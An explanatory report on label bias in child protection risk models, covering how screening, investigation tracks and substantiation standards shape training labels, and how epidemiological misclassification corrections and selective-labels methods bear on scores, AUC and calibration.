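# Label bias from substantiation records in child protection data

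## How a report about a child becomes a training label

Child protection agencies receive reports, which are allegations that a parent or carer has abused or neglected a child. Deciding which reports to investigate is called screening. Substantiation is a worker's formal finding, after an investigation, that the evidence for maltreatment meets the legal standard. In the United States, state and county agencies, usually called child protective services, do this work under state law.

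Some of these agencies now use predictive risk models, which score a child's or a family's risk from administrative records. Developers build these models from a large set of past cases, each with a recorded outcome, called the label, for the model to predict. Maltreatment mostly happens out of sight, so the label has to be a proxy, such as a later substantiation, and it depends on what people chose to look at and how they judged what they found. Label bias is a systematic gap between the label and actual maltreatment that differs between kinds of family or case.

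Federal policy favours these models. In March, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) issued a brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), that describes the models as more accurate and consistent than the manual tools most agencies still use, and lists hotline screening among their uses. By mid-August, ACF had awarded $6 million for pilots to ten jurisdictions: the District of Columbia, Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026).

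### From the call to the finding

A case file begins with somebody's decision to call. Every state obliges certain professionals to report suspected maltreatment, and professionals made 70.9% of the reports in the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the annual federal count. Legal and law enforcement staff made 21.4%, school staff 21.1% and medical staff 11.2%. Friends, neighbours, relatives and other private people made 14.8%, and the rest came from unclassified sources, anonymous callers among them. (These shares cover the reports that agencies accepted. The Bureau calls any incoming allegation a "referral" and keeps the word "report" for accepted ones, a distinction that everyday usage ignores.)

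The caller acts on what they have seen or heard, and if they decide not to call, no agency records anything. Laws can also affect this decision. Texas and Arkansas banned anonymous reports shortly before the federal fiscal year 2024. Texas's yearly total then fell from 249,283 to 233,112 and Arkansas's from 63,732 to 57,371, according to *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a Child Welfare Monitor blog post about the federal report of the same name.

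A screener at the agency then decides whether to accept the report, based on the caller's account and whatever the agency's database already holds on the family. Nobody from the agency has yet seen the child. Screeners turn a report away if it contains no allegation of abuse or neglect, gives too little information to act on, or belongs with another agency. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a memorandum of October 2026, describes that state's procedure. Reports must meet requirements about the child's age, whether staff can locate the child, and whether the alleged perpetrator is a caretaker. A structured intake tool then generates a recommendation from the allegations, followed by a consultation before the final decision.

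A screened-out report can stay in the state's own files as a call with no finding attached. Kentucky's fatality review panel could therefore link 79 of the deaths and near-deaths in its 2024 figures to earlier screened-out reports (Focal News, *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show*, 2026). That is a small number compared with the tens of thousands of reports the state screens out each year, but a death is the kind of event that prompts someone to check for earlier reports. Federal data contain much less about these reports. The Children's Bureau's *National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS) Child File, FFY 2024* (2026) has one record for each child on each report, but only for reports that led to an investigation or assessment. States send the federal government only a total for screened-out reports, and five jurisdictions could not supply that total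 for 2024.

An accepted report follows one of two tracks. On the investigation track, a worker interviews the child and the adults, looks at the home, and must reach a finding on whether maltreatment occurred. On the other track, called alternative response or family assessment, a worker assesses the family's needs and may offer services, but makes no such finding. The agency must transfer the case to investigation before it removes a child from the home. Cases that stay on this track get the disposition "alternative response" whether the child was neglected or unharmed.

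An investigating worker must weigh the evidence against a standard set by state law or policy. New York used to require "some credible evidence", which a worker could find even when the opposing evidence was stronger. It now requires "a fair preponderance of the evidence", which means that maltreatment is more likely than not. Texas changed its definition of neglect, which now requires harm or immediate danger as well as a parent's "blatant disregard" for the consequences. Some states also have a middle category. The *National Study of Child Protective Services Systems and Reform Efforts*, a 2003 federal study, describes "indicated" cases as those with some reason to believe that maltreatment occurred or risk exists, but without the evidence that substantiation requires. Federal statistics count a child in a substantiated or indicated case as a "victim". The study also found that "substantiated"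 could cover cases of significant risk, where maltreatment had not necessarily occurred.

If the evidence falls short, the worker enters "unsubstantiated". The entry covers a malicious allegation and also a true one that nobody could prove.

The agency may then provide services or, in the most serious cases, place the child in foster care or other out-of-home care, which usually needs a court's approval. Whether a family receives services is only loosely related to the finding. Of the 532,228 children whom states counted as victims in 2024, 296,738 received services, and families on the alternative track can receive them without any finding. If the agency provides nothing, its records show no service, even if the family needed help.

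### How many reports get that far

The newest national figures, which the Children's Bureau published in January 2026, cover the year to September 2024. Agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 reports and screened in 47.1% of them. About 2,058,720 reports led to an investigation or an alternative response. Of the children in those reports, Child Welfare Monitor lists 15.8% as victims, 56.2% as having unsubstantiated allegations and 13.9% as receiving an alternative response. Another 11.8% were in the data without any allegation about them, typically because the state responds to every child in a household. Among children with either a victim or an unsubstantiated finding, about 22% were victims.

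Agencies screened in 57.6% of reports in 2017, ten percentage points more than in 2024. Finkelhor and Saito (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, point out that reports have increased over the long run while substantiated cases have declined. Child Welfare Monitor, which is critical of the recent retreat from intervention, attributes much of the decline in substantiated cases to policy. The counts cannot show how much of the decline reflects less maltreatment.

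Differences between places are larger still. The Child Welfare League of America's *Kentucky's Children* (2024) gives the federal counts for Kentucky in 2022, and its *Kentucky's Children* (2026) gives those for 2024. Focal News reported the legislative memorandum's figures for 2025. Kentucky Youth Advocates' *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (2025) covers Jefferson County, which contains Louisville. All Virginia News' *About 1 in 13 Virginia CPS referrals in fiscal 2026* (2026) draws on Virginia's public dashboard.

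| Place and year | Reports received | Share screened in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 4,365,000 (estimate) | 47.1% | Child Welfare Monitor |
| Kentucky, 2022 | 94,868 | 39.9% | CWLA |
| Kentucky, 2024 | 91,234 | 48.6% | CWLA |
| Kentucky, 2025 | 120,300 | 48.9% | Focal News |
| Jefferson County, Kentucky, fiscal 2024 | 19,372 | 24.7% | Kentucky Youth Advocates |
| Virginia, fiscal 2026 | 105,145 | 38.9% | All Virginia News |

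Kentucky's acceptance rate rose by almost nine percentage points in two years, and its largest county accepted reports at about half the statewide rate. The 2025 rate also depends on which reports are counted in the total. Of 120,300 reports, Kentucky investigated 58,778, rejected 33,827 for not meeting its criteria, and flagged 27,695 as needing resources. Excluding the last group raises the share investigated from 48.9% to 63.5%. The state total is also far above the roughly 90,000 reports a year in the federal series, so the two series probably count different things.

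Screening rates also depend on factors other than what callers allege. Kentucky's review panel wrote in 2016 that screening out cases "may also serve to control workload", and in June 2026 the state's workers averaged 30 cases each, above the statutory limit of 25. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission lists common critiques of the intake process, including criteria narrower than the statute, a failure to link repeated reports, and neglect screening that does not distinguish poverty. Rules can also change abruptly. Nebraska had to accept every report from a medical professional about a child aged five or under until it dropped that policy in July 2023.

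Once agencies have made their findings, victim rates differ widely between states. In 2024, New Jersey counted 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine counted 15.4. Maine is unlikely to have more than ten times as much abuse and neglect as New Jersey, as Child Welfare Monitor points out. Pennsylvania sends less serious neglect to a separate service, whose 176,496 reports in 2024 are not in the federal data.

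Virginia accepted 40,859 reports in fiscal 2026, investigated 8,090 and substantiated 2,512. The 32,769 it did not investigate, about four in five, generally went to the alternative track, family assessment, and so ended with no finding. All Virginia News' *Virginia completed more CPS reports in fiscal 2025, but founded findings fell* (2026) reports that family assessments rose from 25,083 to 28,275 between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while substantiated investigations fell from 2,905 to 2,808. Investigators substantiated about a third of their cases in both years. Substantiations fell because fewer reports were sent to investigators, but the drop would appear as a fall in risk in a model trained on Virginia's findings.

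### Building the training table

*A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Hall, Sage and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually build a predictive risk model. They pick an outcome, such as future substantiation, then use a statistical method to find the combination of recorded characteristics that best predicts it. The method might be logistic regression, a set of decision trees or a neural network, and the data often cover thousands of cases with hundreds of characteristics each. These characteristics, or features, come from the agency's own files and sometimes from medical, criminal justice or welfare benefit records.

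Suppose a school nurse reports a seven-year-old on 3 March 2022. That report becomes one row of the training table, holding what the databases contained that day: the child's age, earlier reports about the family, perhaps a parent's own history in foster care. The row must leave out anything recorded later, because a screener using the finished model will not have that information. The developer then searches the records for the two years to 3 March 2024 and labels the row 1 if the chosen event occurred and 0 if it did not. Many tables have a row for each child on each report, so a family with three children and four reports can fill twelve rows. A row cannot be used until its two years have passed, so a model built in December 2026 learns from reports made no later than December 2024. Its training data also reflect the screening rules in force up to then and during the two years after each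 report.

Now take the label "substantiated within two years". For the nurse's report to get a 1, somebody has to report the family again, a screener has to accept the new report, the agency has to send it to investigation, and a worker has to find the evidence sufficient. If there is one later report, the chance of a 1 is

P(label = 1) = r × a × v × f

where *r* is the chance of a new report, *a* the chance that the agency accepts it, *v* the chance that an accepted report goes to investigation, and *f* the chance that the investigation ends in substantiation. Each chance is conditional on the steps before it. Virginia's averages for fiscal 2026 are 0.389 for *a*, 0.198 for *v* and 0.311 for *f*, which multiply to 0.024. With an invented *r* of 0.4, about 1% of rows would get a 1. An agency that investigated half of all its reports and substantiated the same share would get about 6% from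 families who behaved identically. (The real gap would probably be smaller, since the additional investigations would take in weaker allegations.)

If these chances were the same for every family in the table, they would lower all the scores together and leave the ranking of families much as it was. When they differ between families, they can distort the ranking. Jefferson County, which includes Louisville, accepted about a quarter of its reports. State totals imply that the rest of Kentucky accepted roughly 55%, though the reporting years differ slightly. Some of that difference may reflect what people report in Louisville. Any part due to local screening practice would still bias a statewide model toward scoring Louisville's children as safer than children elsewhere in the state.

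A 0 is harder to interpret than a 1 because the table uses it for several different outcomes. The nurse's row gets a 0 if the child was safe. It also gets a 0 if the family moved to another state, if a neighbour thought about calling and did not, if the screener closed the second report, if the agency chose a family assessment, or if the investigator suspected abuse but could not show it.

Testing does not show whether a model predicts maltreatment or only the agency's records of it. Developers usually hold back some rows and check the model's scores against the labels there, often using AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen row labeled 1 above a randomly chosen row labeled 0. Hall and colleagues rate an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 as good. But the held-back labels come from the same screening and investigations as the training labels, so a good AUC means that the model predicts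 the agency's records well.

### The candidate labels

Developers have three main candidates for the label, and each depends on different decisions. A re-report, meaning a new report within some period, requires no decision by the agency, but somebody has to notice a concern and call. Since most reports come from professionals, a family in frequent contact with schools, clinics and the police has more potential callers than a family with less contact. Substantiation also depends on the agency's screening, its choice of track and the worker's judgement of the evidence, but it excludes many reports that led to no further action. Placement outside the home is a more serious and rarer event. It normally requires a worker's assessment of danger and a court's agreement, and it can also depend on whether a relative or a foster home is available.

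Missing labels are a separate problem from wrong ones. If the label is the finding on the current report, screened-out reports and alternative responses have no label, so the model can learn only from cases that earlier workers selected for investigation. If the label instead records findings in a later window, every report has one, but only because missing findings are coded as zeros.

Labels could still be wrong even if an agency investigated every report it received. Investigators often face a child too young to talk and adults who may not be telling the truth, and they can miss abuse or substantiate abuse that did not happen. These errors may be more common for some families than for others.

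## What epidemiology says about outcomes recorded with error

Medical tests miss some infections and report others that do not exist. Epidemiologists have worked out how such errors distort disease rates, and the same mathematics applies to substantiation if one treats it as an imperfect test for maltreatment. Take only the children whose cases a worker has investigated, and assume for now that each child either has or has not suffered maltreatment. (Screening adds a separate problem, because a child whose report the agency screened out never takes the test.)

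Sensitivity (Se) is the share of maltreated children whose cases child protection workers substantiate. Specificity (Sp) is the share of children who were not maltreated whose cases the workers leave unsubstantiated.

### The misclassification formula

Let *x* stand for everything a model knows about a case, such as the child's age and the family's earlier reports. Let p(x) be the share of such cases in which maltreatment really occurred. With probability p(x) the child has suffered maltreatment, and the worker then substantiates with probability Se(x). With probability 1 − p(x) the child has not, and the worker substantiates by mistake with probability 1 − Sp(x). Adding the two gives

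P(substantiated | x) = Se(x)p(x) + (1 − Sp(x))(1 − p(x))

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for the overall rate of a disease. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the version in which both error rates can vary from case to case. A model trained on substantiation records estimates the left-hand side of the formula, but the agency wants to know p(x).

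If Se and Sp are the same for every case, the formula becomes a straight line:

P(substantiated | x) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)p(x)

Suppose sensitivity (Se) is 60% and specificity (Sp) is 95%. Cases with a true maltreatment rate of 5% then have a substantiation rate of 7.75%, and cases with a true rate of 40% have a substantiation rate of 27%. The eightfold difference in risk becomes about 3.5-fold, but the riskier cases still rank higher. The ranking is preserved whenever Se + Sp exceeds 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the substantiation rate is the same whatever the true rate, as when a worker substantiates 30% of cases at random (Se 30%, Sp 70%). If the sum is below 1, the ranking is reversed.

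False findings matter most where maltreatment is rare. At a true rate of 1%, the same error rates would make about nine in ten substantiations false, because nearly all the children would not have been maltreated. Even a low false positive rate can bias an estimate, as a simulation in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* (2023) shows. When the infection test gave no false positives and missed infections equally often in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the estimated odds ratio was at most 3% too high. When 1% of uninfected people tested positive, it was 8% to 38% too high, though in some of these scenarios the test also missed infections more often in one group than in the other. The vaccine looked less protective than it was in all of these scenarios.

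### When error rates differ between families

The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (2024) calls errors in a disease record non-differential if they are equally likely in exposed and unexposed people. For substantiation, that means sensitivity and specificity are the same for every kind of family. If they differ, the errors are differential, and a model can learn differences that do not exist.

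In a hypothetical example, Groups A and B each have 1,000 investigated children, 200 of whom were maltreated. Workers substantiate more readily in Group B, so they catch more maltreatment there and also make more false findings.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Maltreated children | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
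| Correct substantiations | 120 | 140 |
| False substantiations | 40 | 80 |
| All substantiations | 160 (16%) | 220 (22%) |

A model trained on these findings would score Group B's risk more than a third higher than Group A's, although the true rate is 20% in both. More data would not help, since a million cases from each group would still give substantiation rates of 16% and 22%. The error can also reverse a real difference. If Group A's true rate were 25% and Group B's stayed at 20%, workers would substantiate 18.75% of Group A's cases, and the model would still rank it below Group B. The scores would be equal only if Group A's true rate reached 31%.

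Removing the group variable from the data does not solve label bias if other features reveal group membership. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven datasets, five tabular and two of medical images. In the training data, they changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group and varied how well the remaining features could identify that group. They left the test labels unchanged. Biased labels combined with revealing features could do far more harm than a shortage of training examples from the disadvantaged group, which usually gets more attention. Because the researchers introduced the bias themselves, the experiment does not measure how large it is in real records.

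Some errors that vary between cases leave the ranking intact. Menon and colleagues prove this for errors that depend on a case only through its true risk, provided three conditions hold. Se + Sp must exceed 1 everywhere, errors must be most common where the true risk is near 50%, and the rate of missed cases minus the rate of false findings must not rise with risk. Mistakes concentrated in uncertain cases could satisfy these conditions. The result does not cover groups A and B, because workers treat children with the same true risk differently depending on their group.

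Even when errors in the recorded outcome don't change how cases rank by risk, an agency that wants to flag every case with a true risk above 20% needs the error rates to find the score that corresponds to that risk.

### Correcting the rates

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction that solves the straight-line formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

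For Group A this gives (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.55, or 20%. For Group B it gives (0.22 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.60, also 20%, so the correction removes the false difference between the groups.

The false gap disappears only because the calculation uses each group's own error rates. If an analyst knew only the average sensitivity (65%) and specificity (92.5%) across both groups and applied them to everyone, the corrected rates would be 14.8% for Group A and 25.2% for Group B. The false gap would grow from 6 percentage points to more than 10.

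Error rates usually come from a validation study, which compares the test with a better one on a sample of people. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had compared a similar rapid test with a laboratory assay and found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty arose because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

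Nobody has measured the sensitivity and specificity of substantiation against a known truth for different kinds of investigated family, and the correction depends heavily on both. About 22% of American children with a finding in 2024 were counted as victims. If sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 95%, the true rate among these children would be 31%. If sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 85%, it would be 9%, and with a sensitivity of 40% and no false findings it would be 55%. The observed rate leaves a very wide range of possible true rates, although it does rule out some combinations. If substantiation is better than chance, its specificity must be at least 78%.

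Shenk, Shores and colleagues (2023), in *Contamination in Observational Research on Child Maltreatment*, judge that official records probably have low sensitivity and higher specificity. But part of that low sensitivity comes from children whom nobody reported, so it cannot be used as the sensitivity of an investigation.

Developers can also build a correction into training. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, change the penalty for each wrong prediction so that training on the recorded labels matches, on average, training on the true ones. Their method needs the same two error rates. It allows the rates to differ according to the decision made about a case, such as whether to enrol a patient in a programme, but otherwise assumes that they are the same for everyone. Groups A and B would violate that assumption. The paper also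 offers a way to estimate unknown error rates, under further assumptions about how the true and recorded outcomes are related.

### What accuracy statistics measure

Because held-back cases carry the same workers' findings, AUC compares substantiated cases with unsubstantiated ones rather than maltreated children with the rest.

If the error is non-differential, this lowers the AUC in a predictable way. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove a result that one can rewrite as

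measured AUC = 0.5 + d × (true AUC − 0.5)

where *d* is the share of maltreated children among substantiated cases minus their share among unsubstantiated cases. In Group A these shares are 75% and 9.5%, so *d* is about 0.65. A model with a true AUC of 0.80 would measure 0.70, and a perfect model would measure 0.83. In Group B, *d* is 0.56 and the same 0.80 model would measure 0.67. An audit comparing the groups would conclude that the model works less well for Group B, when only the labels are worse.

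This kind of error doesn't change how competing models rank by AUC, so a developer can still use AUC to choose between them. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves a similar result for data in which every 1 is correct but the 0s include both true cases and non-cases, as they would if workers missed a lot of maltreatment but never recorded any that hadn't happened. That result holds only if the 1s are also typical of all true cases.

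With differential error, a model can get a higher measured AUC by predicting the workers' mistakes. A model that uses only group membership, and scores Group B higher than Group A, has no information about maltreatment. Its true AUC is 0.50, but its AUC measured on the substantiation labels is 0.55. A high measured AUC can therefore be a reason for suspicion. With Group A's error rates, a measured AUC of 0.80 would imply a true AUC of 0.96, which is hard to believe for a model that uses only administrative records. Either the labels are more accurate than those error rates suggest, or the model has learned to predict some of the errors.

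Calibration, another common check, has the same weakness. A calibrated model's scores match observed rates, so about 22% of the children it scores at 22% have the outcome. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes calibration as a possible fairness principle, since it makes a given score mean the same risk in every group. A model that gives Group A 16% and Group B 22% is perfectly calibrated to the substantiation records, but as estimates of maltreatment its scores are too low for Group A and too high for Group B.

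### When an extra predictor makes the score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that under label bias an extra feature can improve a model's predictions of the label while making its predictions of the true outcome worse. Developers often run this risk by giving a model every available feature, on the view that useless ones do no harm.

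Their main example uses arrests as a label for crime. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where it takes fewer crimes to build up that record. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes and is less likely to commit another. They are still more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and crime worse.

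Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give an exact expression for the harm. Adding a feature changes the mean squared error against the true outcome by

(extra variance in the label that the feature explains) − 2 × (average covariance of the new score with the true outcome, holding the other features fixed)

The first term is the improvement a developer sees on the label. This improvement counts against the model unless the new score also follows the true outcome closely enough. The paper gives a simpler rule for a single feature that enters the score linearly. The feature should be left out if, given the other features, it is unrelated to the true outcome or its correlation with the true outcome has the opposite sign from its correlation with the label.

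Groups A and B illustrate the expression. Without group membership, the best model predicts the average substantiation rate of 19% for every child. With it, the model predicts 16% for one group and 22% for the other. The squared error against the labels falls from 0.1539 to 0.1530, but the error against maltreatment rises by the same amount, from 0.1601 to 0.1610, because membership is unrelated to maltreatment here. If the labels differed from the truth only by independent random noise, adding features would do no harm.

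Prior agency contact is an obvious feature to examine in this way, and the paper's two case studies suggest different conclusions about it. In the first, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrest cases with real rearrests and simulated crimes. They compared models with and without an indicator for heavily policed areas. Leaving the indicator out helped when they assumed that people arrested in those areas were less likely to reoffend than people of the same age and record arrested elsewhere. Both models included past arrests. Earlier reports to an agency resemble past arrests because they partly reflect what happened to the child, so by that analogy they should stay in the model too.

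The second case study concerned a health programme that selected patients by predicted medical spending, a stand-in for medical need. A model using only current health found more high-need patients at every programme size than one that also used past spending and demographics. Past spending is an earlier version of the label, as an earlier substantiation is in child protection, so the result suggests that including prior contact as a predictor could be harmful. But the simpler model also excluded demographics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of past spending.

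Contact can also change the error rates. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed data on the same kind of health programme, using high spending as the recorded sign of need. The false positive rate was 64% among enrolled patients and 37% among the others, while the false negative rate was 13% among enrolled patients and 39% among the others. The researchers suggest that closer supervision led to more spending at the same level of need. Similarly, more professionals see a family with an open case, and an investigator who reads about four earlier reports may need less evidence to substantiate the fifth. Group B could be families with a history of contact.

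Whether to drop the feature depends on how contact relates to maltreatment once the other features are known, which the agency's records cannot show. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for at least a subset of cases or, failing that, simulating it under a range of assumptions. The argument for exclusion is strongest for features that mainly record how many potential reporters a family meets, and much weaker for a count of past reports, because past maltreatment probably predicts future maltreatment.

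### Treating the finding as human labeling

Statisticians have recently begun to study how people produce the labels used to train models. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split a labeler's error into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the labeler's stable tendencies, and temporary circumstances such as fatigue. They found evidence of all three in a dataset where several people had judged the same pairs of sentences.

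A recorded outcome can be wrong because the case is difficult, the rater is unusually strict or the rater is tired, and all three can happen in an investigation. A baby who cannot describe what happened is a difficult case for any worker, some workers are stricter than others, and a worker with 30 open cases may miss something they would normally notice. Fatigue has little effect on the ranking of families if it occurs at random. The same is true of strictness if strict workers see the same mix of families as lenient ones, but if the strict workers are concentrated in one office, the error becomes differential. Difficulty depends on the child, so the error it causes is likely to be differential. One finding by one worker is not enough to tell which of the three caused an error.

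One remedy is to have experts review a random sample. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a method with three layers. A computer scores every record, ordinary reviewers label a random sample, and an expert labels a random part of that sample. The method uses the expert labels to correct the reviewers' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the computer's scores. In the main simulations of 50,000 records, reviewers labeled about 10%, and experts labeled between a tenth and a quarter of those. When the reviewers' labels were informative, the error of the estimates was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert labels alone.

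An agency could do something similar with closed investigations. Out of 50,000 files, reviewers would reread about 5,000 and an expert panel would decide up to 1,250. The panel could focus on disagreements, as long as every kind of file had a known chance of reaching it. By comparing the panel's decisions with the original findings, the agency would get the separate error rates for different groups of families that it needs for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

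However, these error rates would be measured against the panel's labels. Chew and Williams define the truth as the label that the expert procedure would assign, and say that treating this label as objective fact requires a further assumption. That assumption is a large one in child protection, because the panel would read a file that the original investigator wrote. If the investigator never spoke to the child alone, the panel would not know what the child might have said.

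### The missing reference standard

The comparison with medicine is weakest here because the HIV rapid test could be checked against a laboratory assay, whereas Shenk and colleagues state that no gold-standard measure of child maltreatment exists. The obvious alternatives also have errors. Surveys find many more maltreated children than official records do, but over 40% of people with an official record do not report maltreatment when researchers ask.

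Medicine also lacks a gold-standard test for some diseases, which are the subject of *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (2012). *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (2022) applies the misclassification formula to diagnostic codes, which clinicians and hospitals enter in the course of their work. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, such codes would record a true prevalence of 10% as 16%. Substantiation is more like a diagnostic code than a blood test. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, says publishers of health data should flag labels that individuals assign at their own discretion, which would include every substantiation label.

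A diagnostic code is meant to record whether the patient has the disease, whereas substantiation records whether the evidence met a legal standard. Substantiation therefore depends on the strength of the evidence as well as on whether the child was harmed. When New York replaced "some credible evidence" with a preponderance standard, it presumably lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, even if the children's experiences were the same as before. Some state laws also let workers substantiate a serious risk of harm. Under those laws, a finding about a child who has not yet been hurt is legally correct, but it is a false positive if maltreatment is defined as harm that has already happened. Sensitivity and specificity therefore have no fixed values until maltreatment is defined.

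This also means that label bias can arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose that 1,000 infants and 1,000 ten-year-olds are investigated, and 200 children in each group have been maltreated. Because the ten-year-olds can describe what happened, there is enough evidence to substantiate maltreatment for 150 of the 200, compared with only 100 of the 200 infants. Workers who apply the law perfectly will therefore substantiate 15% of the older children's cases and 10% of the infants'. A model trained on those findings will predict a lower risk for infants, even though maltreatment is equally common in both groups.

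## What econometrics says about outcomes seen only after selection

In the examples so far, workers investigated every child. In practice, most reports never get a finding, because agencies screen them out or send them to the alternative track. Even if investigators substantiated maltreatment whenever it had happened and only then, a model trained on their findings could still be badly wrong, because screeners decide which reports reach investigators.

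### Two ways to treat a missing finding

A developer has two simple options for a report that nobody investigated. They can record it in the training table as "no maltreatment" (zero-coding), or leave it out (dropping), so the model trains only on investigated reports.

The hypothetical Groups A and B in this section are unrelated to those in the previous one. Screeners learn enough from callers to investigate maltreated children more often than others, and they investigate more readily in Group B than in Group A.

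| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Maltreated children | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Share of maltreated children investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Share of other children investigated | 30% | 50% |
| Maltreated children investigated | 900 | 1,200 |
| Other children investigated | 2,550 | 4,250 |
| Rate with zero-coding | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| Rate with dropping | 26.1% | 22.0% |
| True rate | 15% | 15% |

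Zero-coding missing findings makes Group B look a third riskier than Group A, while dropping them makes Group A look almost a fifth riskier than Group B. Both methods use the same investigations, so the direction of the bias depends entirely on which one the developer chooses.

To see why, let s₁ be the share of maltreated children whom screeners send to investigation and s₀ the share of other children. Then

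zero-coded rate = s₁ × true rate

odds after dropping = (s₁ / s₀) × true odds

Odds are the chance of maltreatment divided by the chance of no maltreatment, here 15/85, or 0.176. Dropping uninvestigated cases doubles the odds in Group A (60/30) and multiplies them by 1.6 in Group B (80/50). Group B's screeners find more of the maltreated children, which raises its zero-coded rate. They also investigate many more families without maltreatment, which lowers its rate after dropping.

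Zero-coding, which counts uninvestigated children as not maltreated, gives the true maltreatment rate only if screeners investigate every maltreated child. Dropping uninvestigated children from the data gives the true rate only if screeners investigate maltreated children and other children at the same rate. Developers may not notice that they have chosen zero-coding, because a label such as "substantiation within two years" automatically records uninvestigated children as zeros.

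### When dropping does no harm

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues gave this situation its current name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). One of their examples is bail, where the judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that defendant would fail to appear. Their solution uses differences between decision-makers, as do the natural experiments discussed later. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe how selective labels affect training. The developer wants P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given the recorded features, but a model trained on the visible outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance given those features and a human decision to look.

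The two are equal under two conditions. The first is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that screeners did not act on information that is related to maltreatment but missing from the data. The second is positivity, meaning that every kind of report had some chance of investigation.

Suppose an agency receives 4,000 reports about children under five, of whom 25% have been maltreated, and 6,000 about older children, of whom 10% have. Screeners consider only age, and investigate 70% of the younger children and 20% of the older ones. They find 700 maltreated children in 2,800 investigations of under-fives and 120 in 1,200 investigations of older children. Dropping the uninvestigated children from the data therefore gives rates of 25% and 10%, which are correct for each age group. Coding them as not maltreated gives 17.5% and 2%, and increases the ratio between the two rates from 2.5 to almost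 9.

The overall rate among the investigated children, 20.5%, is still above the true 16%, because screeners investigated a larger share of the riskier age group. An analyst can correct this by weighting each investigated child by one divided by the child's chance of investigation. The 700 younger children then count as 1,000 and the 120 older ones as 600, which gives 1,600 in 10,000.

Medical researchers have long used a similar correction for what they call verification bias. To measure the accuracy of a cancer scan, they compare it with biopsies, but doctors mostly order biopsies for patients with abnormal scans. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal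 scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%.

The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. That would mean about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The corrected specificity is 91%, and the corrected sensitivity is 57%, although the test had seemed to catch nearly every cancer.

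Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans have cancer, and the correction does not change that figure. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that such predictive values are unbiased if selection for the reference test depends only on the test result, but not if doctors also use other information about the patient. Similarly, even when dropping uninvestigated reports gives a risk model the right risk for every kind of report, an AUC calculated from investigated reports alone can be misleading, because the mix of cases among them differs from the mix among all reports.

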